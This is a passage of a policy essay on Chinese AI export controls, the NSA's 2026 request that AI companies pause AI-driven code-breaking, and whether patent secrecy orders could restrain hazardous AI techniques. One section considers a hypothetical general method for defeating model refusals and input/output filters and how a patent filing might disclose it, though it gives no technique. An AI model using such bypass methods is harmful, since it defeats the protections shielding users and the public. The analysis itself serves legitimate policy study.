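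The court's test works fairly well when the main idea comes before the testing. It may be harder to apply to machine learning, where researchers often don't know which idea works until they have trained several networks. Suppose an engineer in Toronto thinks of ten ways to shorten training, and a team in Beijing finds that only one works and changes it substantially. The Beijing team probably supplied some of the substantive content, but it probably would not have if it had merely run the engineer's finished method and confirmed the result. In the earlier three-country example, the Beijing engineer's test for when to stop training would very likely count as substantive content, because it is one of the three parts that save computing power.

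Neither case settles what happens if the engineer stays in Toronto and runs the experiments remotely on servers in China. The Supreme People's Court considered where the inventors were, which suggests the invention was made in Canada. But a challenger could cite CNIPA's reliance on Jiecang's factories to argue that the servers' location matters too. A company in this position would be wise to spend two weeks getting clearance.

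### Selling a patent is a separate step

An applicant cleared to file abroad may still be barred from selling or licensing the technology to a foreigner. *AI 企业出海（三）*, by the lawyers 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), describes two overlapping sets of rules on sending AI technology out of China. One is a licensing system based on a catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The other is the Export Control Law, which covers dual-use goods, technologies and related services.

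A company that files a US application in its own name after clearance has not transferred the invention. If it then sells the application to a company in Texas, it exports technology and has to check the catalogue. It cannot export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one. Under trial measures from 2018, officials reviewing a restricted export that includes patents also consider its effect on national security and on China's ability to develop core technologies.

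The catalogue already had some AI entries. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China revised it to restrict exports of technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The revision also added speech synthesis and interactive AI interfaces. A July 2025 revision, listed in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added battery and lithium technologies but no AI.

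### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The announcement by the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment. The draft would prohibit exports of:

- AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it.
- Core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive category of national data, which Chinese law calls core data.
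- High-performance AI agents built mainly for defence, central government functions or critical infrastructure.

The longer restricted list includes voiceprint recognition, some AI chip designs and AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. It also covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: training with at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's ten best. The American rule on model weights, which never took practical effect, used the same 10^26 threshold. The third test is odd because a competitor's new model could change whether a company's technology is restricted. *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft doesn't identify which rankings count.

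AI agents have separate thresholds. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes three restricted types. One can divide a task into at least 20 steps with set levels of accuracy, another can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, and a third can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time.

These numbers make the rules easier to follow than a general ban on "advanced AI", but they may soon be out of date. The ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

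### What remains open

Under the draft, most foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). A company would need permission to install the model on servers abroad, but could use a simplified licence if the servers were in its own cloud.

The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. American export law has a similar exclusion for published information. 荣 explains that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would face no real restriction because its developer has published the weights. The controls would restrict ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters.

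In its answers to reporters, the Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), listed the open-source release of AI technology among the exports that would get an automatic licence. A Chinese laboratory might therefore have to notify officials before it first posts restricted technology online, while an American one can usually post it without asking. The ministry expects to issue these licences almost immediately and presents them as support for open source. Even so, officials would learn of a release before it happened and could intervene if they later changed the policy.

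A published patent application also seems to count as public technology. If so, a company would not need a licence under the new AI entries to sell the patent abroad after publication, but it might still need one to hand over unpublished code or training settings.

Since the day of the announcement, anyone who transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign owner take control of it must first register with the ministry. This includes transfers of patents and other intellectual property. The requirement also applies to deals that were already under way, and it lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

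荣 links the proposal to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta in December 2025. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. A patent secrecy rule or a confidentiality examination might not have stopped the sale, since the company was selling itself and its technology rather than filing a patent.

China may go further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in July officials discussed with large technology companies whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

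### How often China keeps inventions secret

Outsiders know much less about Chinese practice than about American secrecy orders. When China grants a defence patent, the public patent bulletin lists only the patent's number, filing date and grant date. The defence office also publishes an internal bulletin with summaries of the inventions, but that bulletin is a state secret. Outsiders could in principle count the grants in the public bulletin, but they could not tell how many involve AI or how many applications the office took over from private inventors.

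When the defence office lifts secrecy on a patent, it sends the patent to CNIPA, which turns it into an ordinary patent and announces it. The military released details of several thousand declassified patents in 2017 and 2018, partly so that civilian companies could use them. Vernhes's collection of formerly secret patents also includes Chinese ones. But officials decided these inventions were safe to release, so the declassified patents are a poor guide to what is still secret, particularly in a field as new as generative AI.

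The number of public AI patents shows that China does not keep the whole field secret. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites WIPO data showing that China holds about 60 per cent of the world's AI patents. Chinese laboratories have also published the weights of some of their best models, and published weights are harder to withhold later than a patent application.

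That volume cannot show whether officials hold back a small number of important AI inventions. National Law Review (2026) reports that CNIPA granted about 972,000 invention patents in 2025, roughly 7 per cent fewer than the year before, and suggests that a campaign against irregular applications may have contributed to the fall. If officials had kept even one AI patent in a hundred secret, the total would have changed far too little to notice among changes of that size.

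The public invalidation cases do not help either. They concern a lifting column and a medical device, and both became public because nobody thought the inventions needed secrecy. An AI company whose application had gone to the defence office would have risked prosecution for leaking a state secret if it had taken its complaint to a newspaper, as Davida and Shamir did.

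## The 2026 pause in AI code-breaking research

In autumn 2026 the NSA asked American AI companies to stop using their models to search for weaknesses in encryption, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reportedly agreed. In the 1970s the NSA had failed to win legal control over private cryptography research, and this time it seems to have relied on a request. By December it was considering stricter rules.

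### What the companies published and what they withheld

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack that one of its models had found on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack endangered no one.

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards meant to withstand a future quantum computer. An unreleased model had found a theoretical attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic showed the results to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods.

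Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a third group of findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the government, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery from the statement.

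The companies were therefore more secretive when more people depended on the system. The secret findings concern encryption that people rely on every day, whereas HAWK had no users and the lattice attack was too theoretical to use against the new standards.

### The pauses

The companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

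The most detailed dates come from Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a 6 December Reuters report that relies on two anonymous sources. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work almost stopped in November. The news site The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused too.

Reuters reports that all three companies paused, but VandeHei thinks it is unclear whether they all did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the NSA's order to the week of the agency's public warning, which conflicts with a pause that began in October at the agency's request.

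"Pause" may also be too strong a word. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. If they did, some of the research may have continued under government supervision.

### A warning without details

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptography researcher who called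 such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

The government did not say which algorithms were weak. In its guidance, it told operators of those networks to remove several methods that lack government approval, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone had broken them.

Outsiders soon began to guess what the secret finding was, and Soghoian (2026) collects their theories in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the guidance singled out that the finding might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for web encryption, and that the attack might not need a quantum computer. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. Bitcoin,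 which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to Wheatley.

The government could hardly have avoided giving some clues, because the owners of a system need to know which encryption to replace. Attackers could use any list of that encryption to work out where to look.

The companies' joint statement of 5 December was partly meant to reassure people. It said that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not mention a pause. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) quote a US official who told them exactly that.

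### The rules the NSA is considering

Reuters reports that the NSA has shared three proposals with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

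Reuters could not determine whether the government intends these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Officials often require clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already started on the third proposal. They say they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will probably block some legitimate work too, since a bank testing its own encryption may ask a model the same questions as an attacker.

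### Which legal power could compel a pause

Suppose a French mathematician, in the United States on a temporary visa, works for an AI company in San Francisco that has no government contract. The mathematician uses an unreleased model to find a faster attack on a cipher that banks use. The NSA wants the company to stop the research, hand over the result and take the mathematician off the project.

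A secrecy order would not help the NSA, because such orders apply only to inventions in patent applications. The company has little reason to file an application, since a weakness in somebody else's cipher is not a product. Even if it did file, an order would forbid disclosure but not research. Employees who already knew of the attack could keep improving it, and the order would not cover a separate attack they discovered later.

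Classification doesn't fit much better. The company found this attack with its own staff and money, so the government does not own or control it, and the "born secret" rule for private discoveries covers only nuclear information.

The NSA could still classify its own analysis of the attack, and anyone who accepted a clearance to read that analysis would have to keep it secret. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about the current findings are sworn to secrecy. But the mathematician's original notes would probably not become government information just because the company sent the NSA a copy.

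Export control comes closer, because if the Commerce Department restricted the attack, as it briefly restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company might need a licence to discuss it with the mathematician. But American colleagues could continue the research, and the NSA would not see the attack first. The control would also lapse if the company published the attack, and a ban on publishing would be a prior restraint.

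A contract could achieve everything the NSA wants if the company agreed to it. The government could pay for the research, require clearances and, as in the Manhattan Project, take ownership of the results, which it could then classify. A small research team that coordinates with the NSA would fit easily into this arrangement. But a contract with three companies would not bind other companies or universities.

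A company can refuse a contract, though refusing may harm it. The government reviews advanced AI models under a framework it had not published by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and says outsiders do not know which models it covers or who may read the framework. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public realises and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

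A company that needs approval for its next model has a strong reason to accept the NSA's requests about cryptography. Neither VandeHei nor Reuters reports that the agency threatened anyone, but Caputo and colleagues report that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies on 5 December of the commitments they had made in a White House accord. If such pressure produced the pauses, the companies would find it hard to challenge them in court, because there is no formal order for a judge to review.

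### The case for delay

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case, so he was not arguing for government control of AI research in general.

Altman's view is reasonable because a company does not know which foreign communications the United States can read, or which American systems a discovery would expose, and therefore cannot judge the discovery's full consequences. But OpenAI needs the government's goodwill, so Altman's agreement as its chief executive is weak evidence that the policy is wise.

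Delay would also give people time to repair their systems. An executive order of June 2026 gives government bodies until 2030 or 2031 to upgrade their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin. If an attack became public in 2027, most of that work would still be undone.

The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied, but a delay offers some protection because many secrets matter less as they age.

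VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' research. This seems the best argument for pausing the research rather than just keeping its results secret, because nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed yet. The argument holds even if Chinese researchers are years away from finding the attack themselves.

### The case against

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot.

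One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to code-breaking, a Chinese laboratory could by about January 2027 reach the point where Anthropic stopped in October 2026. It would probably take longer, because the laboratory would also have to look for the same weaknesses and spend enough computing power on them. Even a two-year gap would close in late 2028, well before the first of the government's deadlines.

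A pause could benefit the United States even if the country's lead lasted only a year or two, provided organisations used that time to replace their encryption. But organisations also learn from the research what to replace and how urgently. The companies' secret findings prompted the December warning, so if the companies had stopped work in the spring, the government would have had less reason to hurry.

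Anthropic and OpenAI similarly argue in their joint statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources complained that the leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when everyone wanted to know how weak the older algorithms were.

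A middle course would let the research continue but keep the results secret until systems are safer. Defenders would keep most of the benefit, but spies could steal the results, so the approach would depend on the companies' security.

The proposed first look raises another problem, because the NSA both breaks codes and protects them. Wheatley quotes Soghoian as saying that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. If the NSA saw every finding first, it could use a weakness for spying before anyone repaired it.

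The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The NSA did warn the public this time, sooner than the companies had expected, but Soghoian points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the agency had already known about the weaknesses and used them.

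### Researchers shut out of their own work

The clearance proposal would hurt foreign researchers most, and American AI companies employ them in many countries. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important projects for American staff.

A clearance rule would exclude more people than export controls do, because the government generally gives security clearances only to citizens. A mathematician with permanent residency could be allowed to receive controlled technology but barred from a cryptography project.

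The rule could also undermine its own purpose. An excluded researcher still remembers the method and may take a job in another country, where American clearance rules do not apply. A confidentiality agreement might stop the researcher from repeating the details, but stopping them from using what they had learned to look for a similar attack would be much harder.

The NSA could reduce this risk by letting researchers continue existing projects and requiring clearances only for new ones. Someone would then have to decide when an improved attack becomes a new project. The NSA might also object that the existing projects worry it most.

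## Whether patent secrecy could restrain hazardous AI techniques

The NSA could only ask AI companies to pause their code-breaking research, because secrecy orders apply only to inventions that someone has tried to patent. But some hazardous techniques probably do reach the patent office, and for at least 25 years people have suggested using secrecy orders beyond military technology.

### Proposals to widen the system

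*A Proactive Solution to the Inherent Dangers of Biotechnology* (Parrett, 2001) proposed using the Invention Secrecy Act to keep patents on dangerous biotechnology from the public. The proposal may not have needed a new law, since the Act doesn't define "national security" and an agency could already argue that a recipe for a pathogen endangers it.

Vanzant, in *Dangerous Minds*, considered extending the approach to scientific papers. In 2005 government researchers had published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than fifty million people, and Vanzant feared the consequences if terrorists obtained the genome of smallpox. Under a law modelled on the Act, biologists would have to submit papers to a review board, which could delay publication for up to a year while the government prepared countermeasures.

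Vanzant rejected compulsory review because its drawbacks seemed too great when both the threat of biological terrorism and the protection were uncertain. The first objection was that Congress might lack the constitutional authority to require such a review, because its power over patents doesn't extend to journals. That doubt seems overstated, since the atomic energy laws already restrict private nuclear information whether or not anyone wants a patent. Free speech, which Vanzant also raised, is probably the bigger obstacle. In practice, biologists publish far too many papers for a small agency to review well, and a scientist who disagreed with an order could post the paper anonymously. It would also be hard to write a law that covered new dangers without catching harmless work.

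The USPTO's 2012 inquiry was about foreign competition rather than danger. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”*, Congress had told the office to consider whether secrecy orders should also protect new inventions from exploitation by foreign competitors. A critic writing for IPWatchdog (2012) objected that an economically important invention would then get no patent until it had stopped being so. This is a serious flaw, because an order meant to protect the economy would remove the inventor's main way of making money from the invention. A secrecy order on a missile part also denies the inventor a patent, but it may still protect the country. The inquiry did not lead to a change in the Act.

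### Andreessen's account

The best-known claim that American officials considered secrecy for AI research comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. In July 2024, he described a conversation with Biden administration officials about regulating AI, Fortune (2024) reported. By his account, the officials said that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could now "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". He said this was verbatim.

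It is hard to know how much weight to give this. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) notes that outsiders don't know whom Andreessen met or how the others would recall the meetings, and that the administration's public measures were milder. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz did name some officials they had met, including the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser, but that does not show who made the remark.

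Sam Altman of OpenAI has disputed a related claim by Andreessen, that the Biden administration wanted a few large AI companies to work with the government in return for protection from competition. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, Altman says "I don't think it's true" and recalls meetings with officials where nobody suggested anything of the kind. His reply doesn't address classification. President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks responded "True" to a video of Andreessen's criticisms, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group. Sacks did not work for the Biden administration, so his agreement is not first-hand testimony.

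Whatever the officials said, they would have needed a new law to carry it out, because neither ordinary classification nor the "born secret" rule covers private AI research. Secrecy orders would not have worked either, because nobody can patent an area of mathematics. The NSA's 2026 proposal to require security clearances for AI code-breaking work is the closest thing to an official plan, and it does not involve patents.

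### Limiting who can hold a patent

Some members of Congress want to use patent law against foreign rivals by denying them patents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced on 4 June, would deny US patents to companies on either of two government lists of Chinese military companies, and to companies whose communications equipment or services are on a federal security list. Patents these companies already own would become unenforceable. The President could exempt a company for up to 180 days at a time. John Moolenaar, a sponsor, argues in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Fitzgerald, and Issa Introduce Legislation to Prohibit Adversarial Chinese Patents* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party exploits the American patent system as part of an economic plan to steal innovation.

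Crowell & Moring's *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026 (H.R. 9142)* (2026) warns that China would probably retaliate against American patent owners. In July the bill was still before the House Judiciary Committee.

The bill would not keep inventions secret, because a listed company could still apply for a patent, and the USPTO would still examine the application and ordinarily publish it. Americans could then use the invention without paying. If the invention were a hazardous AI technique, the bill would therefore remove one of the few legal restraints on its use.

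### The case for using secrecy orders

A government worried about an AI technique in a patent application could immediately use a secrecy order. The Act covers private inventors who have taken no government money, and an order can stop the application from being published at the usual 18 months. The government must compensate inventors who can prove a loss, which it does not have to do when it refuses an export licence.

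The USPTO already has security-cleared examiners, a vault and working arrangements with the defence agencies. Those agencies may not know much about AI hazards, but the President could designate another body to review applications, as the President did with Homeland Security in 2003. The burden on inventors would be small if officials remained as selective as they are now. Private inventors have received an average of 15 new orders a year, which Nestor puts at less than 0.003 per cent of applications. Even Vanzant, who opposed compulsory review of papers, calls the Act "an excellent and effective system" for dangerous patents.

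A defender can add that secrecy orders don't have to cover every hazard to be useful, because keeping even one recipe for a weapon out of a searchable database might justify the effort.

How much an order would achieve depends on the technique:

- Would anyone apply for a patent on it?
- Would it already be public by then?
- Would a screener recognise the hazard?
- How soon would someone else discover it?
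- Would the order stop people from using it, or only from talking about it?

### A much cheaper training method

If an inventor found a way to train an advanced AI model for a tenth of the usual cost, many more organisations could build such models, including some that take few precautions.

A large AI company might well keep the method as a trade secret, partly because it would struggle to prove that a rival was using a patented method on private servers. A start-up without enough computers to exploit the method has more reason to apply for a patent. It has to describe the method to sell it, and without legal protection the buyer could take the idea. Nestor cites this problem, known as the Arrow information paradox, as a reason inventors need patents. The start-up would therefore be more likely to receive a secrecy order than the companies with the most computing power.

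University researchers would probably post a paper first. An order could still cover any details the paper left out, but the main idea is often what matters.

The screener would have about two minutes to review an application that mentioned no weapon. It would claim to lower computing bills, as a great many AI applications do. If officials told screeners to refer every method that makes training cheaper, the defence agencies would receive very many harmless ones, and it would be hard to identify the important method before anyone had tried it on a large model.

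Other teams would be looking for the same savings. Suppose five rival teams work on the problem independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding the method in any year. The chance that none of them finds it is 17 per cent after one year and 3 per cent after two. Secrecy orders in the main peacetime study lasted about four years on average, so for most of that time a rival would probably already have the method. The rival might keep it secret too, but more people would still know it.

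If officials mainly feared that cheap training would reach careless developers, the order might delay this a little. But it would not stop the owner from training models with the method, including dangerous ones, and it might even help the owner keep its lead.

### A method for removing safeguards

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check the models' inputs and outputs. Suppose someone finds a general method for defeating these protections.

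A security company that has developed a test for weak AI safeguards, or a way to strengthen them, is most likely to file a patent application that discloses an attack. It might describe the attack in the background section to explain what the invention is for, and the enablement rule might force it to give details. Criminals have no reason to disclose their methods to the patent office. Many researchers would tell the developer privately or publish the flaw instead of applying, and people who break safeguards for amusement would share it online.

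A screener might miss the hazard, because testing software for faults is an ordinary commercial activity. A defence agency would be more likely to notice it, especially since the government briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, reportedly over worries about bypassing safeguards. But the method might not stay secret for long. Anyone with access to a model can experiment on it, so far more people could discover such a method than could discover a new training method.

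A secrecy order could also hinder repair of the flaw. Under the strictest type of order, the security company would need the Commissioner's written consent to tell the model's developer about the flaw, unless the developer already knew. The government could consent quickly, but only after realising that consent was needed. Meanwhile, the order would not bind a criminal who had found the same method independently.

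Keeping a method secret has more lasting value when the model is open than when it is closed. The developer of a closed model can repair it on its own servers, after which there may be little reason for secrecy. Nobody can repair every copy of an open model that people have already downloaded. But those people can also study the model's weights in detail, which makes it easier for them to find the method themselves.

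### A toxin designed by AI

The patent secrecy system is better suited to a case where a company asks an AI model to design proteins for a new medicine and one of the results turns out to be an exceptionally powerful toxin.

The company could have good reason to apply for a patent, because some toxins are useful in medicine and drug companies depend heavily on patents. It would probably keep the design confidential until it had filed, since publishing first is much more likely to forfeit patent rights in many other countries than in the United States. A screener could therefore be the first person outside the company to see the design.

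The screener would also have something familiar to look for, because chemical warfare agents have been on the American security category list since at least 1971. If the application gave the protein's toxicity, the screener might recognise the danger even without knowing about AI. The danger would be easier to miss if the protein were one line in a table of thousands of designs. Disclosure rules could encourage such lists, because an applicant who claims a broad class of molecules has to describe more than a few of them.

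The toxin might stay secret for longer than a training method, because fewer people would be looking for it. If two other teams each had a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a year, the chance that neither had found it would be 81 per cent after one year and 66 per cent after two. But someone with a similar model might design a different, equally deadly toxin, which an order on the first would not cover. If the AI method that produced the toxin was already public, the order would keep only one of its results secret.

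Secrecy matters more for a toxin design than for a nuclear weapon design, which is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. Vanzant reported that the cost of reading DNA had fallen from about a dollar per unit in the mid-1990s to a tenth of a cent, and that making DNA had also become cheaper. Making and delivering a toxin still takes skill, but a published design can save an attacker much of the work.

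A secrecy order would not forbid the company to make the toxin, but criminal law already forbids making one as a weapon, so the order would only need to control the information. There might be no separate law against using the other two techniques.

### What wider secrecy would cost

More frequent secrecy orders would give companies more reason to avoid the patent office. A private inventor's chance of receiving an order is currently about one in 40,000, too small to affect most decisions about whether to file. If officials imposed orders on one in every hundred AI applications, a company that filed 50 a year could expect one every two years and might stop applying for patents on its training methods. The government would then know less about the most important techniques than it does now, because a screener at least reads the ones in patent applications.

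The effect would probably be worst for small firms, as it was in the Second World War. Large AI companies can afford to use their own inventions without selling them, so they could rely on trade secrecy more easily.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether AI systems are safe. Independent researchers often find problems that developers miss, but a company under a strict order would need permission to explain the secret method to them. Foreign evaluators might have even more trouble getting access. The government's framework for reviewing advanced models is unpublished, and Conner notes that outsiders don't know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

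Secrecy can also delay defences, which often come from the same information as the attack. The researchers who published the 1918 influenza genome said publication was necessary for better diagnostic tests, treatments and prevention. Vanzant, writing several years later, thought the lack of any resulting harm suggested that fears about publication might be misplaced. One harmless case is weak evidence about the next, but it shows that officials have to consider the treatments they might delay as well as the attacks they might prevent.

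### Narrower orders and a published list

Officials could reduce some of these drawbacks by writing narrower orders. An order on a method for removing a model's safeguards could cover only the working details, let the applicant tell affected developers immediately, and end once those developers had repaired their models. While an order on a toxin was in force, officials could warn companies that make DNA to order not to supply the sequence. The rules already allow permits and the removal of sensitive passages, so much of this would need no new law.

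A fixed limit on secrecy, like the one-year limit Vanzant considered for biology papers, would put pressure on the government to prepare before the secrecy ended. This would work well for a flaw that someone can repair, but badly for a toxin with no antidote, which would be just as dangerous after a year. It isn't clear what the government would prepare if the secret were a cheaper training method.

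The published category list that Nestor proposes would give inventors fair warning. The redacted American list of 2009 shows only broad headings, such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply", which are identical to those of 1971. AI therefore seems to have had no heading of its own in 2009, although an entry under another heading could have covered it. Nestor sees little danger in releasing somewhat more specific descriptions.

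The objection that hostile readers could combine harmless-looking entries is known as the mosaic theory. Nestor takes it seriously because software has made it much easier to collect and combine information, but also cites scholars who accuse agencies of using the theory to hide embarrassing facts. An enemy would surely learn very little from an entry such as "proteins of extreme toxicity", but a rival might learn where to look from an entry for one particular way of making models cheaper to train.

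If the list were public, an AI company that found its training method on it would know before filing that a secrecy order was possible, and could decide to keep the method as a trade secret instead. The government could prevent this by requiring companies to report listed techniques even if they didn't want patents, as the atomic energy laws do for nuclear inventions. That would require a new law, and officials would have to define the techniques clearly enough for companies to know what to report.

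### Disclosure before filing

Nestor's other proposal concerns the one-year grace period for inventors who publish before they apply for a patent. Since 2013, American law has also protected an inventor who publishes first from someone who independently publishes the same thing later. For example, an engineer who posts a method in March can still apply for a patent in October, even if another engineer posts the same method in May.

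Nestor reasonably worries that this encourages inventors to reveal a dangerous invention before any screener sees it. Nestor's claim that the 2013 reform made matters worse by excusing more disclosures abroad is less convincing. Before the reform, using or selling an invention in another country did not normally count against an American patent. The reform made such use or sale count, but gave inventors a one-year grace period.

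Nestor rejects abolishing the exceptions for everyone, because that would punish a huge number of inventors for a few secrecy orders. Nestor proposes removing them only for inventions that could come under an order, and only if the government published a usable list. Nestor admits that even this could be unfair. Compensation under the Act depends on the invention being patentable, so an inventor who had revealed part of an invention too early might be placed under an order covering the rest and receive no compensation.

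The change would probably affect few developers of hazardous AI techniques. University researchers who post a training method often don't want a patent, so the threat of losing one would not stop them. A drug company that wants patents in Europe or China already has to be careful about publishing early. The rule would mainly influence small inventors who want only an American patent. These might include a security researcher who publishes a flaw so that developers can repair it, then applies to patent the repair.
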